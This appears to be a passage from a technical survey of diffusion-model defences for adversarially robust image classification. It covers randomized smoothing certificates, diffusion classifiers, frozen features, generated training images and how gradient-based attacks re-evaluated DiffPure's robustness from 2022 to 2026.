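| Best specialised training | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The zeros come from the cap on the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5, so accuracy at the next radius in the table would be zero even with a perfect denoiser and classifier.

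The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the previous record and more than twice the 33% of Salman and colleagues. The advantage shrinks as the radius grows. One specialised method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, although Carlini and colleagues claim the lead up to 2.0. At 3.0 the pretrained models are ten points behind. Certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 requires that no more than three of the 10,000 noisy copies get a different label. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model sometimes reconstructs an object of another class at such noise levels.

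On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters, combined with a vision transformer, achieved certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5 and 32.1% at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is higher on ImageNet, even though it has a thousand classes. Cohen and colleagues had explained that larger images are easier to certify because they tolerate more noise per pixel before their content becomes unrecognizable.

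Part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues came from the stronger classifiers. When Carlini and colleagues replaced the transformer, which had been trained on a larger dataset, with a network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. This was still well above the 41% that Salman and colleagues reached with a custom denoiser and an older classifier. A 2021 attempt to use a diffusion model for smoothing reached only 42%, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the quality of the models available at the time.

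The exact figures have also been hard to reproduce. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) ran the same diffusion model and classifier on ImageNet at σ of 0.5 and 1.0 and got certified accuracies two to six points lower.

### Why generative training helps

To find out why a diffusion model works better than a custom denoiser, Carlini and colleagues trained seven new diffusion models on CIFAR-10, varying only the training noise levels. They then measured how accurately an unchanged classifier labelled the denoised images, without using adversarial attacks or computing robustness certificates.

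| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A model trained on several noise levels denoises each of them better than a model trained on that level alone. At σ = 0.5, training on the full range raises accuracy by 12 points. Training on noise far above the tested level adds little, and at σ = 1.0 it slightly lowers accuracy. Most of the benefit comes from training on noise levels up to the one in use, which generative training already does.

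Carlini and colleagues also compared one-shot denoising with the usual process of many small random steps. The one-shot estimate, an average of the plausible clean images, is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process produces a single sharp image but invents details that can turn the object into something else. They attribute this to the fresh noise that each step adds, which destroys information about the original. They published example images for this comparison but no accuracy figures.

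They did measure a deterministic sampler from the EDM family of diffusion models, which takes many steps but adds no fresh noise. It gave higher accuracy than one-shot denoising at every noise level, so taking several steps does not in itself reduce accuracy. At σ = 1.0, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.8% with the classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and from 50.8% to 54.0% with the transformer. However, the sampler calls the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy, which adds up to a lot of computation when a certificate requires 10,000 copies or more.

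### A poor denoiser cannot make the certificate false

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f, even a random one. In diffusion denoised smoothing, f is the diffusion model and the classifier together. If the diffusion model invents details or reconstructs the wrong animal, these mistakes are part of f, and the vote already includes their effect. The proof doesn't require the diffusion model to remove the adversarial perturbation, to have seen similar images in training, or even to denoise.

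Suppose a broken denoiser returned the same grey square for every input. The classifier would give all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, and the procedure would certify the largest possible radius. The certificate would be valid, because no perturbation could change the label. But certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only about 10%, because the classifier would give every image the same one of ten labels.

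Less extreme mismatches usually scatter the votes, which shortens the radius or leads to an abstention. One of Carlini and colleagues' seven models was trained only on noise of 0.25. When they used it on noise of 0.5, the classifier recognized 16.2% of the images, against 72.3% with the standard model. A smoothed classifier built on the mismatched model would certify few images correctly, but its certificates would be as trustworthy as any others.

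The main advantage of smoothing over purification as a way to reuse a diffusion model is that its robustness can be evaluated without running an attack. A purifier has to be tested against attacks, and a weak attack overstates its robustness. With smoothing, an unsuitable diffusion model results in low certified accuracy, which anyone can measure on clean, labelled test images. The certified figures are lower than those measured for purification, partly because they are lower bounds. With the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10 and perturbations of l2 length 0.5, Nie and colleagues measured 78.58% robust accuracy for DiffPure, while Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% with smoothing.

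The proof depends on the steps around the diffusion model. The noise must be Gaussian, drawn independently for each copy, and have the same standard deviation σ as in the formula, and the attacker must not know its values in advance. Someone who forgot to convert between the pixel scales could claim radii twice as large as those proved, but choosing the wrong timestep would only make the denoising worse.

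### Choosing the noise level for each image

The best ImageNet results at different radii come from different noise levels (σ). Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object to comparing these best values with the results of a single classifier. No actual system achieves them all, because it would have to know the best σ for each image beforehand.

They built a system that chooses, using the fact that one diffusion model can denoise at every level. It starts with the highest σ and accepts the label if a majority of the copies agree on it. If not, it tries the next lower σ, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. An attacker could defeat this cascade in two ways: by changing the label at the level where it stops, or by creating a majority for a wrong label at a higher level. The certified radius therefore takes the smaller of two limits:

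R = min{ σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p), min over k′ > k and y ≠ ŷ of σ_k′ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_k′,y) }

The cascade stops at level k with label ŷ, whose share at that level is at least p. At a higher level k′, another label y has a share of at most p_k′,y.

On ImageNet, with a different classifier from Carlini and colleagues', a fixed σ of 1.0 gave 30.6% certified accuracy at radius 0 and 12.6% at radius 2.0. The cascade raised these to 69.0% and 14.6%. Fine-tuning the diffusion model as well gave 72.5% and 14.1%. The cascade seems to work better with a shared diffusion model than with separate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 80.5% at radius 0 with a pretrained diffusion model, compared with 70.7% with three classifiers trained separately on noisy images.

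The cascade depends on the higher levels abstaining when they would be wrong. With a fixed σ of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, errors on images without a clear majority made up 43.8% of the test set, and confident errors made up 7.6%. The cascade reduced errors without a clear majority to 5.0% but raised confident errors to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin trace some of the confident errors to the diffusion model, which can reconstruct a particular class because of the background. A confident error stops the cascade before it reaches a more accurate level and produces a valid certificate for the wrong label.

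Sun and colleagues use a separate network to predict the best σ for each image. An attacker could target this prediction too, so they smooth the predictor and certify it in the same way. Their proof requires only that σ stays constant within the certified region. The final radius is the smaller of the predictor's and the classifier's radii, and the two certificates share the permitted 0.1% error probability.

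Sun and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet:

| Method | Fine-tuned for the task | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | Nothing | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | Nothing | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Predicted σ | Nothing (predictor trained) | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Predicted σ | Classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
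| Cascade | Diffusion model | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their fine-tuned version beats the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But the unmodified models with a fixed σ of 0.5 do better than either version of the predictor at every radius up to 1.5. Predicting σ is mainly useful for people who also want some protection at radius 2.0, which σ = 0.5 can't certify with this number of samples.

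### The highest certified accuracies since 2022

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest ImageNet figures of 2025 in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They leave the diffusion model unchanged but fine-tune the classifier on denoised images, with noise chosen to make the denoising errors especially misleading. They certify 74% of images at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. The unmodified pipeline certified 62%, 54%, 30% and 13% in the same test.

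The test used only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points and doesn't clearly exceed the 71.1% achieved in 2022 with a larger classifier. The improvement at radius 3.0, from 13% to 29%, is much larger relative to the uncertainty. It suggests that the weakness at large radii arises partly because the classifier wasn't trained on denoised images, and that retraining it can reduce the weakness without a better diffusion model.

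*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures for a different measure of size, the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. On CIFAR-10 it gives 86.1% at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison had 29.2%. The method achieves these figures and a nearly tenfold speedup by calculating how noise passes through a locally linearized version of the model. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't use this approximation, so the two kinds of certificate are equally strong only if the calculation also accounts for the linearization error.

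### What the certificate leaves out

The certified perturbations are small. Cohen and colleagues illustrate that a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which proposes a version with many denoising steps, acknowledges that smoothing still certifies only small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images.

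The guarantee is for l2 perturbations and proves little about other kinds. Covering every l-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image takes a certified l2 radius of about 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues certified only 7.3% of images with the unmodified models at σ = 1.0. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, the usual l-infinity limit of 4/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 6.1, almost twice the largest radius that σ = 1.0 can certify with 10,000 copies. The certificate therefore can't cover any ImageNet picture against every perturbation allowed in the standard l-infinity test. Rotating a picture or changing its colours generally produces an even larger l2 distance, so the proof doesn't cover those changes either, although the defence may resist some of them.

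The proof also doesn't rule out abstentions. It covers the ideal smoothed classifier, whereas a real system estimates that classifier's answer from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can reduce the majority to just over one half, which leaves the ideal label unchanged but will often make the real system abstain. If an automatic system must act on every image, forcing an abstention may be almost as useful to the attacker as forcing an error. On unattacked ImageNet pictures, the abstention rate fell from 12% with 100 copies to 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

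Predicting an image's label takes much less time than certifying it. Using an ordinary ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card, and proposes a surrogate model that infers the radius instead of sampling anew for each image.

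A diffusion model slows certification because every noisy copy has to pass through it. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an Nvidia A100, so their 100,000 copies took about two minutes for each 32-by-32-pixel image. With 10,000 copies on a consumer card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds at a fixed σ, 20 seconds on average with the cascade, and 23 seconds with a predicted σ. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate from 10,000 copies would take over four hours if that is the time for one copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch. When the classifier is a commercial service, like the four that Salman and colleagues protected with their denoisers, such a certificate also requires 10,000 queries.

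## Using the model as classifier, feature extractor or source of training data

Purification and denoised smoothing both pass a denoised image to an ordinary classifier, which may still react to any part of the perturbation the denoiser leaves. Researchers have also used diffusion models to classify images directly, to supply internal features to a small trained classifier, and to generate extra images for adversarial training.

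### Classifying by denoising error

Many diffusion models take a class label along with the noisy image, so that a user can ask for a picture of a particular class. The right label, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat, helps the model estimate the noise. A diffusion classifier therefore tries every label and picks the one that gives the most accurate estimate.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a defence on this idea, the Robust Diffusion Classifier. For an image x and a label y, it calculates the average error

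ℓ_y(x) = E[ w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

over random noise ε and timesteps t, with w_t as the weight of each timestep. Apart from a constant, −ℓ_y(x) is a lower bound on log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability that the model assigns to x among images of class y. If the bound is tight and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(−ℓ_k(x))

where k runs over all the classes. The bound doesn't actually have to be tight: if it falls short by the same amount for every class, the shortfall cancels. If some classes are more common than others, the classifier adds log p(y) to the score of each.

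Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and a photograph of a cat gives average errors of 4.1, 5.0 and 7.3.

| Label tried | Average error | exp(−error) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.1 | 0.0166 | 69% |
| Dog | 5.0 | 0.0067 | 28% |
| Ship | 7.3 | 0.0007 | 3% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the errors. To change the answer to "dog", an attacker has to close the gap of 0.9 between the cat and dog errors. A perturbation that raised the cat error to 4.9 and lowered the dog error to 4.7 would make the probabilities 43% for cat, 53% for dog and 4% for the third class.

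### How the diffusion classifier performs under attack

On CIFAR-10, this classifier alone kept only 35.94% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. Chen and colleagues therefore added a preliminary step, likelihood maximization, which makes five small updates to the image to reduce the denoising error computed without a label, while keeping every pixel within 8/255 of the input. This step is a kind of purification, similar to the methods that search for a more natural image near the input.

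They compared the result with other defences on 512 test images. The l2 limit is 0.5, and the times are for one image on a consumer graphics card.

| Defence | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Spatial attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (l-infinity) with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% | 0.60 |
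| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 1.43 |

Chen and colleagues got the 75.67% robust accuracy with a diffusion model they trained to estimate the noise for all ten classes at once, because an ordinary one can only try one label per call. They used the published model as its teacher. Used directly, the published model had a higher robust accuracy, 80.07%, but took 9.86 seconds per image.

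When Chen and colleagues trained the faster variant with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it classified 82.48% of test images correctly but had 0% robust accuracy and could no longer generate images. They suspect that the robustness comes from training a network to denoise, which forces it to learn robust features, while training it only to separate classes does not. But a generative classifier is not necessarily robust, since a score-based one in their comparison, which calculates the likelihood by a different method, also had 0% robust accuracy.

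The main doubt about the 75.67% is that the attack used approximate gradients. Exact gradients through the preliminary updates require second derivatives, which need too much memory for five updates, so Chen and colleagues computed gradients as if the updates returned the image unchanged. With a single update, robust accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation. These figures are close, but the error might grow over five updates, and in Lee and Kim's tests a similar approximation overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by almost 35 points.

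Robustness also depends on randomness in the updates. Each update normally uses one randomly chosen timestep, and averaging over all timesteps gives the same expected update with less randomness. When Chen and colleagues applied the updates before an ordinary classifier, averaging reduced robust accuracy from 71.68% to 2.34%. With the diffusion classifier and the published model, it fell only from 80.07% to 73.24%, so the diffusion classifier depends much less on this randomness.

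The results for the spatial attack are harder to interpret because the diffusion classifier alone had exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack. The classifier may be extremely resistant to small shifts of pixels, or the attack may have been badly suited to it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that a perfect diffusion model would achieve 100% robust accuracy. They define "perfect" as having the smallest possible error on both the training and the test images, so the model in effect stores every test image with its label. Even the largest permitted perturbation is far smaller than the usual distance between two photographs, so an attacked image stays closest to its own original. The 100% figure is therefore little evidence of how accurate the model would be on new images.

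On CIFAR-100, the method reached 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained classifier and 7.81% for DiffPure. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, its lead over adversarial training was only 1.76 points, well within the sampling error for 256 images.

### A certified diffusion classifier

A proof of robustness would remove the uncertainty about attacks. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first derives one for the plain diffusion classifier. Each class's error is an average over Gaussian noise, which limits how fast the error, and therefore the class probabilities, can change as the image changes. The guarantee is weak, because it can never certify an l2 radius above 0.39, and the average radius in the paper's tests was 0.156.

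Randomized smoothing gives larger radii, but it requires a classifier that works on noisy images. The plain diffusion classifier expects a clean one. Chen and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Denoise the noisy copy in one call, without a label, to obtain a reference image.
3. Add more noise to the noisy copy, at many levels above the first, and denoise each result once for every label.
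4. For each label, add up the weighted squared distances between these denoised images and the reference, and vote for the label with the smallest total.
5. Repeat with 10,000 noisy copies and calculate the certified radius from the votes.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the diffusion classifier had a certified accuracy of 82.2% at an l2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. DensePure, the best earlier method in the comparison, denoises images and passes them to a conventional classifier trained on extra data. Its certified accuracy was about six points lower at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, but less than one point lower at 1.0. The diffusion classifier used a single off-the-shelf model and no extra data.

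The certificate covers this noisy version of the classifier, so it doesn't confirm the Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67%. Chen and colleagues report results only up to a radius of 1.0, which is too small to include every l-infinity perturbation of 8/255.

The method is also extremely slow. With 10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, one certificate takes 100 million calls to the diffusion model. (The paper gives a figure ten times higher, which doesn't match its formula.) At the 825 noisy images per second that Carlini and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 system, one certificate would take about 34 hours. Using 100 noise levels cuts the time by a factor of ten and still certifies 80.7% at radius 0.25.

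The computation required grows in proportion to the number of classes, which is a serious problem for ImageNet's thousand. Chen and colleagues used a quick first pass to discard unlikely classes, and used the same noise for every class so that they could compare classes fairly with fewer noise levels. They tested ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels because, they said, no class-conditional model was available at 256 by 256. The method certified 38.3% of pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 29.3% for DensePure. Carlini and colleagues had certified 71.1% at that radius on full-size pictures, using a conventional classifier trained on more data.

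### Frozen features with a small trained classifier

A diffusion network's internal activations also contain information about what an image shows. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used these activations without changing the network. They added a fixed amount of noise to an image, passed it through a diffusion model trained without labels, and averaged the activations of one block into a list of numbers. They then trained a small classifier, or head, to predict the label from this list, without using adversarial examples. The head was either a single linear layer or a single attention layer.

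On ImageNet, the linear head had 61.9% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under a ten-step gradient attack. The attention head was more accurate on clean images, at 74.3%, but less robust, at 39.0%. On CIFAR-10, a linear head reached 49% under a 20-step attack, while three classifiers whose pretraining, but not final training, had included adversarial examples reached between 3% and 18%. The results tables don't include the size of the perturbations, so these figures are difficult to compare with those for other defences.

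Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are less accurate than the best adversarially trained ones, both on clean images and under attack. They recommend the method because it requires few resources.

Even the reported robustness is doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all the linear heads fell to about 5% under AutoAttack. The attention heads scored 46% to 56% under AutoAttack, but 33% to 44% under APGD, one of its component attacks. Accuracy under a complete AutoAttack should never be higher than under one of its components. The random noise added at every evaluation is a likely cause of this discrepancy, because it makes single gradients unreliable.

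Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested one of these attention heads with gradients averaged over the random noise, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also trained a linear head on a different diffusion model and kept the noise fixed. This head resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier but wasn't competitive with adversarial training. The frozen features therefore seem to have some robustness, though much less than the first tests suggested.

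Yagoda and colleagues applied the same approach to object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them. One detector's mean average precision fell from 59.24 on clean images to 36.46 when they attacked its classifications. Another detector, with more noise added to its input, scored lower on clean images, at 45.43, but fell only to 41.85 under attack.

### Generated images for adversarial training

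In adversarial training, a classifier eventually overfits, becoming more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. More training images delay this, and a diffusion model can produce as many as needed. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used a class-conditional diffusion model to generate up to 50 million labelled CIFAR-10 images for adversarial training. The diffusion model had been trained only on CIFAR-10, so the method required no additional photographs. The best classifier reached 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.25% clean accuracy.

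Bartoldson and colleagues later extended this recipe in their scaling study and reached 74%. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10, practically the same as the Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67%, which had been well ahead of adversarial training in 2024. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or optimization when they classify an image. Huang and colleagues note that its competitive entries therefore all rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard figure is more reliable than the Robust Diffusion Classifier's because the standard attacks can be applied directly to adversarially trained classifiers.

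Huang and colleagues asked whether the diffusion model could contribute more than images. While training a classifier on an attacked image x̂, they also run a frozen diffusion model on a lightly noised copy x_t of the original. They then reward the classifier for forming similar internal features. The total loss is

L = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h_C(x̂)), h_D(x_t) )

L_AT is the usual loss for adversarial training, and h_C and h_D are the features of the classifier and the diffusion model. The small network g translates one kind of feature into the other, and the cosine measures how similar they are. The weight λ was 1.2 in all the main experiments. The extra term lengthened training by only about 4% on CIFAR-10, because the repeated attacks take up most of the training time.

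The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three classifiers are convolutional networks and the last is a vision transformer. Training length also differs between the rows.

| Classifier | Generated images | Without the diffusion features | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
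| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Generated images make a much larger difference than the features do. In the three rows with generated images, the features add less than one percentage point. The largest gain from the features that Huang and colleagues report with such images on CIFAR-10 is 1.27 points, for a ViT-B/2 trained with 20 million of them. The features also raise clean accuracy slightly and help more against l2 attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, they raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% and another's from 54.88% to 55.53%.

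The choice of diffusion model matters less than the way it was trained. In the test with one million images, robust accuracy was 63.35% without any features, 63.60% with features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, and 64.09% with features from a CIFAR-10 model. Huang and colleagues then trained a network to predict labels instead of noise, using the same design as the diffusion model's encoder and the same kind of noisy images. Its features lowered robust accuracy to 62.62%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which training only to predict labels removed all robustness. Noisy inputs and a suitable architecture don't seem to be enough without training to denoise.

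Huang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three other widely used image models. Training collapsed within the first few epochs, even when they reduced λ to 0.1. They attribute the collapse to those models not being trained to denoise, but they didn't isolate that cause as they had with the label-predicting network.

### Cost, retraining and ease of testing

The approaches demand very different things from whoever deploys them.

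| Approach | Use of the diffusion model for each image | What the user has to train | Main difficulty in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | About 100 calls for DiffPure | Nothing | Random noise and long gradient calculations |
| Denoised smoothing | One call per noisy copy | Nothing | Certificates take thousands of copies |
| Diffusion classifier | Many calls, usually repeated for every class | Nothing, if a model with the right classes exists | Second derivatives, if preliminary updates are used |
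| Frozen features | Part of one call | A small head | Random noise |
| Generated images | None | The whole classifier, on attacked images | None beyond the standard attacks |

Mei, Dong and Xu (2024) report in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* that classifying one image with DiffPure takes 14.26 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 1.12 billion for ResNet-18, a small conventional network. They reduced the count for a diffusion-based classifier to 27.09 billion, but to do so they had to train their own small diffusion model instead of reusing an existing one. Their model turns each photograph into a fixed pattern that represents its class.

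When the diffusion model generates training images, it is used only during training, so the finished classifier is as fast as any other of its size. This suits a system that processes many images. But the approach requires retraining the classifier, so it can't protect a commercial service that offers only query access. A diffusion classifier replaces the conventional classifier, but adding a class means finding or training a diffusion model that recognizes it, whereas a purifier works without class information. Frozen features are a compromise, since a new class requires only labelled examples and a new head.

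Generated images also don't remove adversarial training's main weakness, which is that its protection depends on the type of attack. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the classifier trained on generated images against l-infinity attacks kept only 2.93% accuracy under the spatial attack. DiffPure did little better, at 12.89%, although Nie and colleagues had measured 55.0% for it with a different classifier and a weaker gradient calculation.

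## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in 2022 to 42.75% in 2026 because the tests improved, while the defence stayed the same. A purifier has no proven guarantee of robustness, so its score depends on the attack used to test it. An attacker who knows the whole defence needs to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input, through every denoising step. Early tests used poor approximations of this gradient and often scored a randomised defence on a single run.

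### Calculating a gradient through the purifier

*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, memory use, and randomness. Memory is a problem because gradient software normally stores the results of every network layer, and DiffPure passes each image through its network 100 times. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried the ordinary calculation on an energy-based purifier and found that it no longer fitted on a 16-gigabyte graphics card beyond 150 steps.

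The way around this that requires the least computation is gradient approximation by identity (usually called BPDA), which was used to test PurSAMERE and the Robust Diffusion Classifier. It treats the classifier's gradient at the purified image as the gradient at the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this reasonable for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which change an image very little. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation doesn't hold for them. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure scored 86.08% under an attack with this approximation and 41.76% under one with exact gradients.

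Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for DiffPure's original evaluation. This method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, then solves a second equation backwards from the output to recover the gradient without storing the intermediate states. The gradient would be exact if the solver were perfect, but real solvers take finite steps, which introduce errors.

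Lee and Kim used a third method, the surrogate process, when they attacked shortened purifiers. A shortened purifier removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps, so the gradient computation fits in memory. The tester then scores the attacked images on the full purifier, for which the gradient is only approximate, though it is correct for the shortened one.

Exact gradients are also possible, by recomputation (gradient checkpointing). The forward pass saves only the image and the noise at each step and discards the network's internal results. The backward pass then takes the steps in reverse order, recomputes one step at a time from its saved image, and applies the chain rule:

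∂L/∂x_t = (∂L/∂x_{t−1}) · (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t)

Here x_t is the image before a denoising step, x_{t−1} is the image after it, and L is the loss. Only one step's internal results are in memory at any time. In the tests on the energy-based purifier, memory use stayed constant regardless of the number of steps, and the calculation took about twice as long.

An exact gradient still describes only one random run. The next purification of the same image draws different noise and has a different gradient. Testers therefore average over N runs, a technique called expectation over transformation:

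g = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(φ_i(x)), y)

where φ_i is the i-th random purification, f the classifier and y the correct label. Most tests average 10 to 20 runs. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, repeated the calculation 20 times for one CIFAR-10 image and found that the averages kept getting closer together until N reached about 64. Randomness and computing cost together are what make these defences so difficult to evaluate, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also cites a test where accuracy dropped to 16.8% once the randomness was under control.

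### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

Lee and Kim changed the 2022 test by replacing adjoint gradients with surrogate ones, and AutoAttack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps of a set size. They used 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for each combination of gradient and attack. The 70.64% figure is from Nie and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and Kim.

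| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Switching to surrogate gradients while keeping AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only seven points, and switching to PGD while keeping adjoint gradients makes the attack no stronger than the original. Making both changes lowers accuracy by almost 24 points. A tester who tried only one of them could easily have concluded that the 2022 result was sound.

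Guided purification's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% when the attack used the identity approximation to 24.06% when it used the surrogate. For an older score-based purifier, it fell from 66.91% to 33.48% in the same comparison.

In 2026 Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack DiffPure, which is built on a continuous-time diffusion model, and a similar purifier built on a discrete-time one. They scored each attacked image both with a single purification and by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. All the tests in the next table use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

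| Year and purifier | Gradient and attack | Purifications per answer | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, DiffPure | Adjoint, AutoAttack | 1 | 512 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| 2023, DiffPure | Surrogate, PGD | 1 | 512 | About 90% | 46.84% |
| 2026, DiffPure | Exact, adaptive PGD | 1 | 510 | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| 2026, DiffPure | Exact, adaptive PGD | 50 | 510 | 93.33% | 42.75% |
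| 2026, discrete model | Exact, adaptive PGD | 1 | 510 | 85.69% | 40.20% |
| 2026, discrete model | Exact, adaptive PGD | 50 | 510 | 92.94% | 35.29% |

The rows aren't successive measurements of one quantity, because the 35.29% belongs to a different purifier from DiffPure and the 42.75% comes from a defence that purifies every image 50 times. The closest match to Lee and Kim's 46.84% is the 45.69%. With about 510 images, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points, so the two are indistinguishable. Du and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also running the surrogate attack on their own images, and it left accuracy about eight points higher than the exact gradients did.

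Other tests gave similar results. *ADBM* (2024) measured 42.16% for DiffPure at the usual noise level, and Chen and colleagues measured 44.53% when they compared it with the diffusion classifier. DiffPure's accuracy at this limit therefore seems to be in the low to mid 40s, more than 20 percentage points below the best adversarially trained classifier in the original comparison.

Du and colleagues attacked an energy-based purifier using exact gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 6.08%. The original evaluation, which used the identity approximation, had reported 54.90%. Du and colleagues had retrained the purifier with smoother activation functions to make its gradients usable, but the retraining explains little of the drop, because the retrained purifier still had 49.80% robust accuracy when attacked with the identity approximation.

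On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy under attacks that used exact gradients was 22% for a ResNet-50 and 34% for a WideResNet-50-2, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% reported in 2022. The exact-gradient tests used only 100 images, and the difference for the WideResNet-50-2 is not much more than two standard errors.

### How many purifications count as one answer

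An attacked image may get the right label after one purification and a wrong one after the next, so "robust accuracy" can mean at least three things. A tester can purify the image once, take a majority vote over 11 purifications (taken here to require at least six correct labels), or require all 11 to be right. The table shows how often the image counts as correct under each method if a share q of its purifications lead to the right label.

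| Share q | One purification | Majority of 11 | All 11 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 92% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 8% | Practically 0% |

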